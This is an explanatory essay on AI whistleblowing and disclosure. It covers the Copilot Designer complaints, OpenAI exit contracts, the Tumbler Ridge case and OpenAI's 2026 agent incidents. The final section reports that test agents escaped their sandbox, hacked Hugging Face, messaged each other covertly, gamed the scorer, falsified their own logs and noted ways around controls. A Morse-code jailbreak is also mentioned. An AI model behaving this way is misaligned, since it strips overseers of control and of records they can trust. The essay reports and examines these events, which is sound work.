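In a letter quoted by Fortune (2024), Jones also said that one of the most concerning risks was that the tool added harmful content to images even when the request was harmless. *Shane Jones*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that requests mentioning abortion rights tended to produce demons and monsters, and that some requests about car accidents produced sexualised pictures of women.

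Jones tried one channel after another:

1. He reported the problem inside Microsoft. He says that he used the company's security incident system, which replied that the matter was outside its remit, suggested he use OpenAI's website and closed the case.
2. He wrote to OpenAI as instructed and got no answer.
3. He posted an open letter to OpenAI's directors on LinkedIn, asking them to take the product off the market until it had better safeguards. His managers told him that Microsoft's legal team wanted the post removed. He took it down on the understanding that the lawyers would explain why, but he never got an explanation, although he asked repeatedly.
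4. He wrote to US senators and met staff of the Senate committee that covers commerce and technology.
5. In March 2024 he wrote to Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and to Microsoft's own directors. Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* quotes his complaint that he had "repeatedly urged" Microsoft to withdraw the tool and that it had refused.

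Microsoft responded that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones, although he said he had already used them. It also said it had arranged meetings between him and its responsible AI staff. Both companies said they had investigated his concern immediately and found nothing wrong with their safeguards.

Copilot Designer was open to the public, so reporters at the television network CNBC could check part of this themselves. They reproduced the kinds of images Jones had described, which supports his complaint about harmful images but not necessarily his claim to have found a way round the safeguards. He had also written that Microsoft knew of risks it was not disclosing, which nobody could confirm by using the tool.

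Jones also had some evidence that the fault lay in Microsoft's product rather than in OpenAI's model. He said that ChatGPT, which also used DALL-E 3, would not give the same harmful results because OpenAI had put different safeguards around it. If so, Microsoft sent him to the wrong company when it referred him to OpenAI, because it could have fixed much of the problem itself.

Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, but some of the requests that had produced the images stopped working. It is unclear how much of this was due to Jones. Around the same time, fake explicit pictures of the singer Taylor Swift were spreading online, allegedly made with tools that included Copilot Designer, and Microsoft announced that it was blocking certain requests and suspending users who kept trying them. OpenAI met with Jones and confirmed that it had added safeguards to products that used DALL-E 3. It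 later thanked him publicly for finding that people could use Morse code to get images that its system would have refused to make if asked in English.

The FTC acknowledged receiving the letter, but there is no public sign that it took further action. Jones still worked at Microsoft when AIWI described his case.

Jones spoke up much faster than the people who knew about the Indian test. His warning reached the public about a month after his discovery and the FTC after about three months. Microsoft should not get credit for this, since its lawyers had asked him to delete his first public letter. Jones is better counted as an employee who spoke despite his employer. His case also shows that a complaint can achieve little when every recipient can reasonably say that someone else should deal with it.

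### What investors have to publish

US securities law requires publicly traded companies to report their finances every quarter and punishes false statements, so outsiders can closely follow Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI. Large companies have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their figures, which means the public learns within weeks when Amazon's stake in a developer has changed in value. By contrast, the public took about a year and a half to learn that Microsoft had skipped a safety review.

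These rules exist to protect people who buy shares in Amazon or Microsoft. The legal test is usually whether a reasonable shareholder would consider a fact important. At a company as large as Microsoft, an unreviewed chatbot trial would almost certainly fail that test, even if it might interest a safety regulator. Companies also have to list the main risks to their business, but a general warning that AI products may cause harm does not help an inspector decide which model to examine.

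The same rules may become more useful as investors' stakes in AI developers grow. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is now large enough that if a safety failure seriously reduced Anthropic's value, the loss could matter to Amazon's shareholders, and Amazon might have to report it. The filing would probably still come after news of the failure, because Amazon would not have to mention the failure until it had caused financial damage.

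### Microsoft and the firing of Altman

OpenAI's directors fired Altman on November 17, 2023, without telling Microsoft beforehand. Nadella testified that he was surprised, and that somebody should have called him as OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he could not get clear reasons from the directors and suspected there had been some "jealousies".

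The directors had given Nadella at least a general explanation. According to California Insider, they cited a "consistent pattern of lying", a lack of candour and concerns about safety protocols. He was not convinced. On November 18 he had Microsoft's lawyers draw up papers for a new company for OpenAI's staff. Microsoft then offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds of them said they would leave.

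This meant that if the directors held firm, they might be left in charge of a company with no staff. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, testified that he changed his mind because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI. The board then voted to take Altman back. Microsoft had no vote in these decisions, but it influenced the outcome because it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs.

Nadella openly said he wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, and to stop Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. He also said that a mass departure would be very bad for both OpenAI and Microsoft, and that he had wanted to help the directors regain control of their employees. If he wanted to help the directors do that, offering to hire those employees was a strange way to do it,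 though it may have kept them from going to competitors.

The directors had Sutskever's memo, but Nadella said that he could not get specifics out of them, so it would be unfair to conclude that Microsoft knew of serious safety failures and ignored them. An investor that hears only vague accusations against a successful chief executive has good reason to protect its money. It is harder to say whether Nadella would have acted differently if the directors had shown him the evidence. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and its products depended on OpenAI's models, so it needed the company to keep running whether or not the accusations were true.

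Microsoft was also not a neutral judge of the board's concerns. Altman had failed to tell the directors, among other things, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. It is unclear whether anyone mentioned this to Nadella that weekend, but a full account of the directors' concerns about safety procedures would have had to include a complaint about his own company.

Lawyers at the trial showed the jury texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed who might join the new board. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on the board in July 2024, while competition regulators in Europe and the United States were examining its influence over OpenAI. Business Standard's *Microsoft, Apple Drop OpenAI Board Plans As Scrutiny Grows* (2024) quotes Microsoft as saying it was "confident in the company's direction" and no longer needed the role. Regulators who want to keep large investors at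 a distance from AI developers have sound reasons, but an investor who doesn't attend board meetings has less information to report.

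## Departing staff, leaks and open letters, 2024 to 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo was free to criticise OpenAI when he told reporters about Microsoft's unreviewed GPT-4 test, because he had refused to sign the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. Refusing could have cost him most of what he had earned there.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earn, or "vest", over time. According to Business Insider, start-up employees often accept lower starting salaries in exchange for equity that could later be worth millions. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported what OpenAI did with this equity when people resigned. According to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), OpenAI gave leavers highly restrictive documents and little time to sign them, and told those who refused that they could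 lose equity they had already vested.

Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's reporter, Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement that barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. A listener can treat silence as bad news only if she knows that the speaker was free to talk, and before May 2024 an outsider could not tell whether a silent former employee had no concerns or had signed the agreement.

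Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Futurism reported that he told people at the time he had given it up.

OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. Altman wrote that the provision should never have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Vox then published papers that made his denial harder to believe. According to Business Insider, they included April 2023 incorporation documents, signed by Altman, giving the company that handles OpenAI's equity sweeping powers to take it back. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI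 Used Equity to Silence Dissent* notes that other senior executives had signed such documents too. Altman's signature does not prove that he lied, because chief executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely.

Within days of the second report, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his stake. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* reports that Jason Kwon, by then the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019. It had therefore been in place for about five years before the public heard of it, and press coverage led OpenAI to drop it within about a week. The leaked documents were probably decisive, since OpenAI could hardly dispute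 its own contracts.

Some restrictions survived. Neowin also reports that a former employee complained that the papers he signed when he *joined* still limited what he could say. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, worried in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had not said whether it would let its critics sell their equity. OpenAI was a private company, so a former employee who could not take part in the sales it arranged might be unable to turn valuable equity into cash.

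### The complaint to the SEC

In June 2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices financial markets. Their lawyers followed up with a letter on July 1, and sent a copy to Congress. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) was based on a copy from the office of Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who has campaigned against such agreements for over a decade. The whistleblowers' law firm set out the four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

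- The ban on criticism made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report.

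The SEC can pay people whose reports lead to a successful case, so the whistleblowers may have hoped for money as well as reform. This hardly affects their credibility, because the SEC could read the contracts they had attached.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. This answered only the first allegation, and did not address past use of the terms. The whistleblowers had anticipated this defence, noting in their letter that the SEC punished the contractor KBR in its first case of this kind even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording.

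The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to their complaint, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. In Congress, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1, asking for the revised contracts and for details of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to talk to federal authorities and whether OpenAI had granted it, and he requested supporting records. This was shrewd, because the company might have preferred to describe its policy. He introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025.

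### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) on June 4. They argued that AI companies know a lot about their systems' risks, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and many of the risks that worried the signatories did not yet involve breaking the law.

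They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would set up an anonymous way for staff and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism and let people raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protected trade secrets.
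4. It would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious. The signatories conceded that people should first use a company's anonymous process once it had an adequate one, but said that until then people should stay free to go to the public.

Saunders, who signed the letter, explains why the second principle names several recipients. He wants reports to reach the whole board and outside bodies at the same time, so that someone without a stake in the company can judge them. A hotline to a single director would not satisfy the principle, because that director could identify the caller and bury an embarrassing report. He also suggests that an employee might know a process had failed if, for example, the company promised an answer within 30 days and none came. In his example, she then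 talks to a reporter while revealing as little confidential material as she can.

Eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI, and all four who were still there signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. The letter contained no new facts about any model, but the signatures showed that some of OpenAI's staff were unwilling to be seen asking for permission to speak.

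### Specific facts

Staff also passed on facts about particular decisions. On July 12, 2024, the Post reported employees' claims that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May release date. The tests were meant to catch catastrophic dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. Grassley's letter quotes employees saying the company had "squeezed" and "skirted" its own procedures. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". Both sides may have been describing the same hurried week. Test logs could show whether the staff had left anything out, but outsiders had no access to them. By the time of the report, the model had been on sale for about two months.

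The most consequential leak of the period concerned OpenAI's handling of a ChatGPT user. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to call the Canadian police. OpenAI suspended the account but did not call them.

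OpenAI confirmed most of the Journal's report almost immediately, so readers did not have to rely on the newspaper's sources for long. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports the company's statement that staff had considered a referral and decided that the messages did not justify one. The police knew about the account before the public did, because OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports the province's statement that OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the attack and did not mention the account. *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026), on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's site, credits the Journal with revealing the matter.

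Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence, summoned OpenAI's leaders to Ottawa on February 24. Afterwards he said they had brought no "substantial new safety measures", according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that the justice minister threatened legislation. Two days later an OpenAI vice-president, O’Leary (2026), wrote to Solomon with commitments that included a direct contact for Canadian police. She disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police under its current rules.

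That admission helps make sense of a dispute that was still going on in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes lawsuits by victims' families and survivors, who say OpenAI's investigators had judged the messages a "credible threat of gun violence against real people". OpenAI says it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Both can be true, since a threat can be credible without being imminent. If so, OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, and the rule was too strict. The company has since relaxed it to allow for users who never mention a target or a date.

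The September lawsuits went further and claimed that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, or someone under him had overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. The complaint that Bond quotes makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they lack direct proof. Kwon called the claim "absolutely false". The plaintiffs' lawyers gain if the company looks callous, and Kwon, who supervises the investigators, was defending his own department. Internal messages would probably settle the question, and the lawsuits may force OpenAI to produce them.

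In June, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have procedures for users in crisis, including cases of violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on September 21, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked for a change to the criminal law (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). On September 29, after new media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would take up AI safety that autumn, though it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge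 ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

This leak moved officials far more than the sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit did, because it concerned one decision, the company confirmed it, and the harm was terrible and recent. But the leak came too late to help the victims. About a dozen people had known in June 2025, and there is no sign that any of them went to the police on their own. This is understandable, since they would have had to hand over a customer's private conversations against their employer's decision, because of a crime that might never happen. A call also might not have prevented the attack, although British Columbia claims it would have. CP24 reports that the authorities had already dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had detained her more than once under mental health law.

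### General warnings

Most departing staff who speak publicly give an opinion about where a company is heading. Saunders told a US Senate committee in September 2024 that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (Saunders, 2024). Kokotajlo was a little more specific, telling Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there were left. The company could have corrected that number, but its published reply did not dispute it. Kokotajlo admitted that he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving.

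Several people left AI companies in one week of February 2026, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes their reasons. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times article over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that users had trusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor" and that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to break its own rules. The plan was already public, so her article disclosed nothing new. But OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. Outsiders can watch for a breach of either promise, and her article gave them a reason to do so.

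Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same week with a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, and said he planned to study poetry. A regulator could do very little with the letter because Sharma did not identify a model, a decision or a test. He may have had no particular failure in mind, or he may have felt bound by confidentiality. Tech Brew criticized employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then disappear.

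The same article counts two co-founders of Musk's xAI who left that week with friendly farewells. People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, so a list of departures can easily make the evidence of a safety problem look stronger than it is.

Jacob Coxon was blunter when he resigned from Anthropic later in 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He accused both of racing to build systems they might be unable to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

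Hubinger's statement is probably more useful to an overseer than Coxon's, because he still worked at Anthropic, had a financial reason to reassure people, and was describing something within his own job. An official could ask Anthropic what plan it does have, but nobody can check Hubinger's probability estimate, which is a personal judgement. He was also able to write this under his own name, whereas two years earlier four OpenAI employees had hidden theirs to make much milder requests.

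A resignation is better evidence that a departing employee is sincere than that they are right, because sincere people with the same access disagree. Employees who are satisfied also seldom write open letters.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The statement appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

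The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their names drew attention to the statement, but they also made it different in kind from the 2024 letter. An employee who signs beside her chief executive takes hardly any risk, so her signature reveals little about whether she would contradict him. Agreement among competitors is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The companies compete for customers, but their interests coincide on this question because each could slow down more easily if its rivals had to as well. In the cheap talk models, a second expert with the same bias adds no information.

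According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Lobbying costs money and leaves traces, so it may be a better guide to what a company wants than the statements its executives sign. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

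### Why OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, as the Wall Street Journal reported in February. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about the company's safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised. She denies the allegation.

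Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower laws, present the case as part of a pattern and stress that she was dismissed within weeks of objecting. The timing is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, because objecting to risky products is part of a safety executive's job and almost any dismissal of one will come soon after an objection. But a company that wanted to punish a critic would probably not say so, and it could use a personnel complaint as a convenient reason. Both accounts could also be partly right, if managers acted on a real complaint more harshly because she had annoyed them.

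Better evidence would show when the male employee complained, who decided to dismiss her, whether they knew of her objections, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints about other executives. None of this is public, and OpenAI could reasonably cite both employees' privacy as a reason not to disclose it. Sayidali and colleagues argue more convincingly that the uncertainty is itself a warning to everyone still at the company. A colleague with a safety concern can decide that speaking up is risky without proof of retaliation.

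The dispute over her dismissal also drew attention away from her concerns about child safety. Those concerns might have been correct even if she did discriminate against a colleague. Outsiders could test the product to partly check whether OpenAI had adequate protections for children.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The Next Web repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). On August 18 The Next Web added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said.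 The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams now handled biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described nearly the same arrangement in different terms, saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, was also moving to narrower work on AI systems that improve themselves.

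A reader who saw only the first version would have thought that OpenAI had stopped assessing catastrophic risks, while one who saw only the denial would have thought that nothing had changed. For safety, it matters whether anyone still has a full view of the risks and can stop a release. The Next Web says that people inside the product teams may find it harder to say no, but that a central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities, so somebody there could still slow development, although the company did not say who.

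The report was useful even though its main word was disputed. To rebut the story, OpenAI named the executive in charge of this work for the first time, so officials now know whom to ask about how the company judges catastrophic risk.

The case also shows how old opinions can become attached to new facts. The Financial Times quoted Jan Leike, who used to lead an OpenAI safety team, as saying that the company was ignoring safety to build shiny products. He had said almost the same thing when he resigned in May 2024. He had since joined Anthropic, and nothing suggests he had inside knowledge of a reorganisation two years after he left.

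### Leaving for a rival

Many departing staff join competing developers or start their own companies, which gives them a commercial reason to criticise their old employer. That is a reason to ask for more evidence and to check whether the criticism came before the new job. Leike's criticism came before his new job, so it is harder to dismiss as marketing. Coxon criticised the company he was leaving and its main competitor in the same sentence, so it is hard to accuse him of helping either.

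Equity in a former employer, by contrast, discourages criticism of it. In July 2026 Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher named Ho, one day after he had started a company. His OpenAI equity was still locked up, and he called it a "huge proportion of my net worth". A founder in that position can lose money by criticising OpenAI, because the criticism may lower the value of his stake and the company may make it harder to sell. He will probably keep quiet about all but the most serious problems, so a warning from him would deserve more weight than the same warning from someone who had sold all their equity. He resembles the commercial partner in the earlier numerical example, who seldom reports a flaw but is usually right when he does.

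A new employer can also limit what a departing employee says. A developer that hires a competitor's safety researcher has to worry about being sued over trade secrets, and may not want to start an argument about safety practices it shares. Staff also move in both directions, as when OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, so each company employs people who know something about the other's weaknesses. This could encourage exposure or mutual restraint, but there is too little evidence to say which is more common.

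People who leave for non-profit work avoid most of these conflicts, though they have causes to promote. Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run Maiden Labs, a non-profit that studies AI risks. He told Bond that the companies profiting from AI are still the only ones examining its safety systems. He was on the team the year before the Tumbler Ridge decision, so his account is better evidence of how such a team operates than of what happened in that case.

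### When disclosure does harm

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A leaked description of how a model works could help a less careful developer copy it, and details of an unrepaired safeguard could help criminals. Users' conversations are private. Employees also have grudges, and may believe that a risk is grave because everyone around them does. Goldman reports that in 2024 prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought that safety advocates exaggerated the threat and that AGI was decades away. That timeline now looks too long, since by 2026 OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly talking about AGI's arrival. But as the critics argued more broadly, a sincere insider can still be wrong about a danger.

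Saunders replies by separating three kinds of information. He thinks anyone should be free to discuss opinions and public facts. Confidential information about a risk should go to people who can assess it, and sometimes to the public. Public statements should not reveal trade secrets, meaning details that would help a competitor copy a system. His examples of bad conduct include an employee who skips a working reporting process and posts an angry message containing intellectual property, and another who uses a forum for safety concerns to attack her manager.

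This is a sensible scheme, but the categories overlap. The best evidence that a safeguard fails may be the exact method of defeating it. Whoever decides that the internal process has failed is also the one who wants to publish, and may be impatient or mistaken. A regulator with technical staff could solve much of this by receiving the sensitive details in confidence. Without one, an employee who can't reach anyone able to help may have to disclose too much to the public or stay silent.

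The leaks whose content is known have posed little danger. Knowing about exit contracts, a rushed test schedule, an argument about calling the police or a change to an organisation chart would not help anyone build or attack a model. Other leaks are harder to judge. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information learned of the firings from an unnamed person but could not find out what the two had allegedly disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether the information was dangerous or just embarrassing to the company.

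## OpenAI's agent incidents and the firings of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers over confidential information around October 1, 2026, and these three responded publicly. One of them had been a contact for outsiders investigating OpenAI's AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In July, agents under test had broken into another company's servers, and over the next two months the public learned of further incidents at a German website, an Australian Medicare site and several US government sites. OpenAI's staff, suppliers and hosts were in the best position to reveal these incidents, but most of the first reports came from others.

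### Who announced the Hugging Face break-in

The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, looking for something that would help them pass the test.

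Hugging Face noticed the intruder, shut it out and told the public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 an alert pointed OpenAI to strange activity in its research systems. A day later its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and these matched ones Hugging Face knew the attacker had taken. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

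The public heard about the break-in five days after it began and learned who had caused it five days later. Later accounts disagree about who spoke first. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the affair from OpenAI's announcement. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, stresses that OpenAI spoke only after Hugging Face had. Hugging Face announced the attack first, but OpenAI was the first to say that its own models had carried it out. OpenAI's admission was less voluntary than it may look, because Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation and might soon have worked out the rest.

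In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack, but also wrote that its own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the July 19 alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems and was not at first connected with Hugging Face, but a reader could easily have thought that OpenAI had caught the break-in by itself. Within a week, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had failed to notice the break-in for about a week, and iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026) carried the story on July 28. OpenAI's technical report later confirmed this.

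Hugging Face had its own interests. It had to make the embarrassing admission that an intruder had got in. It also took the opportunity to say that commercial AI models had refused to help it analyse the attack and that a freely available model had done the analysis. Its business depends on people using freely available models. These interests are no reason to doubt its dates, which OpenAI accepts.

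Another affected company identified itself in much the same way. On July 27 Hugging Face mentioned that the agents had also got into a test environment at an outside provider. The next day the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud company, confirmed that one of its customers was affected, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI wrote that day that its agents had used accounts on four services, which it did not name. Its technical report a month later named Modal but still called another of the services "Organization 1".

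### What people inside OpenAI had already seen

The July attack followed earlier incidents at OpenAI that outsiders did not know about. In May, agents in training found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal software store, although most of them were supposed to work alone. By May 26, some had also reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team observed both behaviours in late May.

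Another warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to agents taking a hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after the software store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, repaired it and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again. The leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand why the agents' messages, which the other team had noticed about six weeks earlier, mattered.

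OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The people who saw them in May had the kind of safety information that overseers want, but it did not reach the right people even within their own company. They may not have thought it was important, because models often cheat on tests and an agent leaving a note for another agent might have looked like one more example. If so, a whistleblower law or a hotline would probably have made no difference, since people don't use either to report something that seems routine.

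The newsletter article *What happened* mentions an anonymous OpenAI insider who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and described agents leaving notes on how to get around the company's controls. The remark is weak evidence because it is anonymous and second-hand, but it fits what OpenAI has since published about May and June.

At least one supplier also knew part of the story. OpenAI reported a security flaw to JFrog, the maker of the software store, on July 6, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It is unclear whether JFrog learned that AI agents had found and used the flaw. If it did not, it had no reason to think the report concerned anything but ordinary software maintenance.

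### METR's investigation

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the work. They published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR also found that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions. This affected about 7% of the records it checked, and is a problem for anyone who has to rely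 on such records, including METR.

The limits on the work were considerable:

- OpenAI chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. The events of May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the whole affair were all out of scope.
- The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two, and OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions and fill gaps that they had pointed out.
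- METR could describe the general terms of its engagement. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, though METR said that, except where the report noted it, nothing important to its conclusions had gone.
- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

METR admitted to a conflict of interest in a footnote. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Few interested sources are this frank, and readers should probably assume that the report's claims are accurate but stated with restraint.

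Critics thought the limits were too tight. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the exercise to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. A September 9 letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited press reports that the company had allowed data from only one week. That description is a little unfair, because the agreed scope covered 18 days, but nearly all the records METR reviewed came from the last seven.

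The more serious problem is that METR had no mandate to find out who at OpenAI had noticed the warnings or why nobody acted on them. METR could say a lot about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the public still depends on OpenAI's own account of how its staff handled the warnings.

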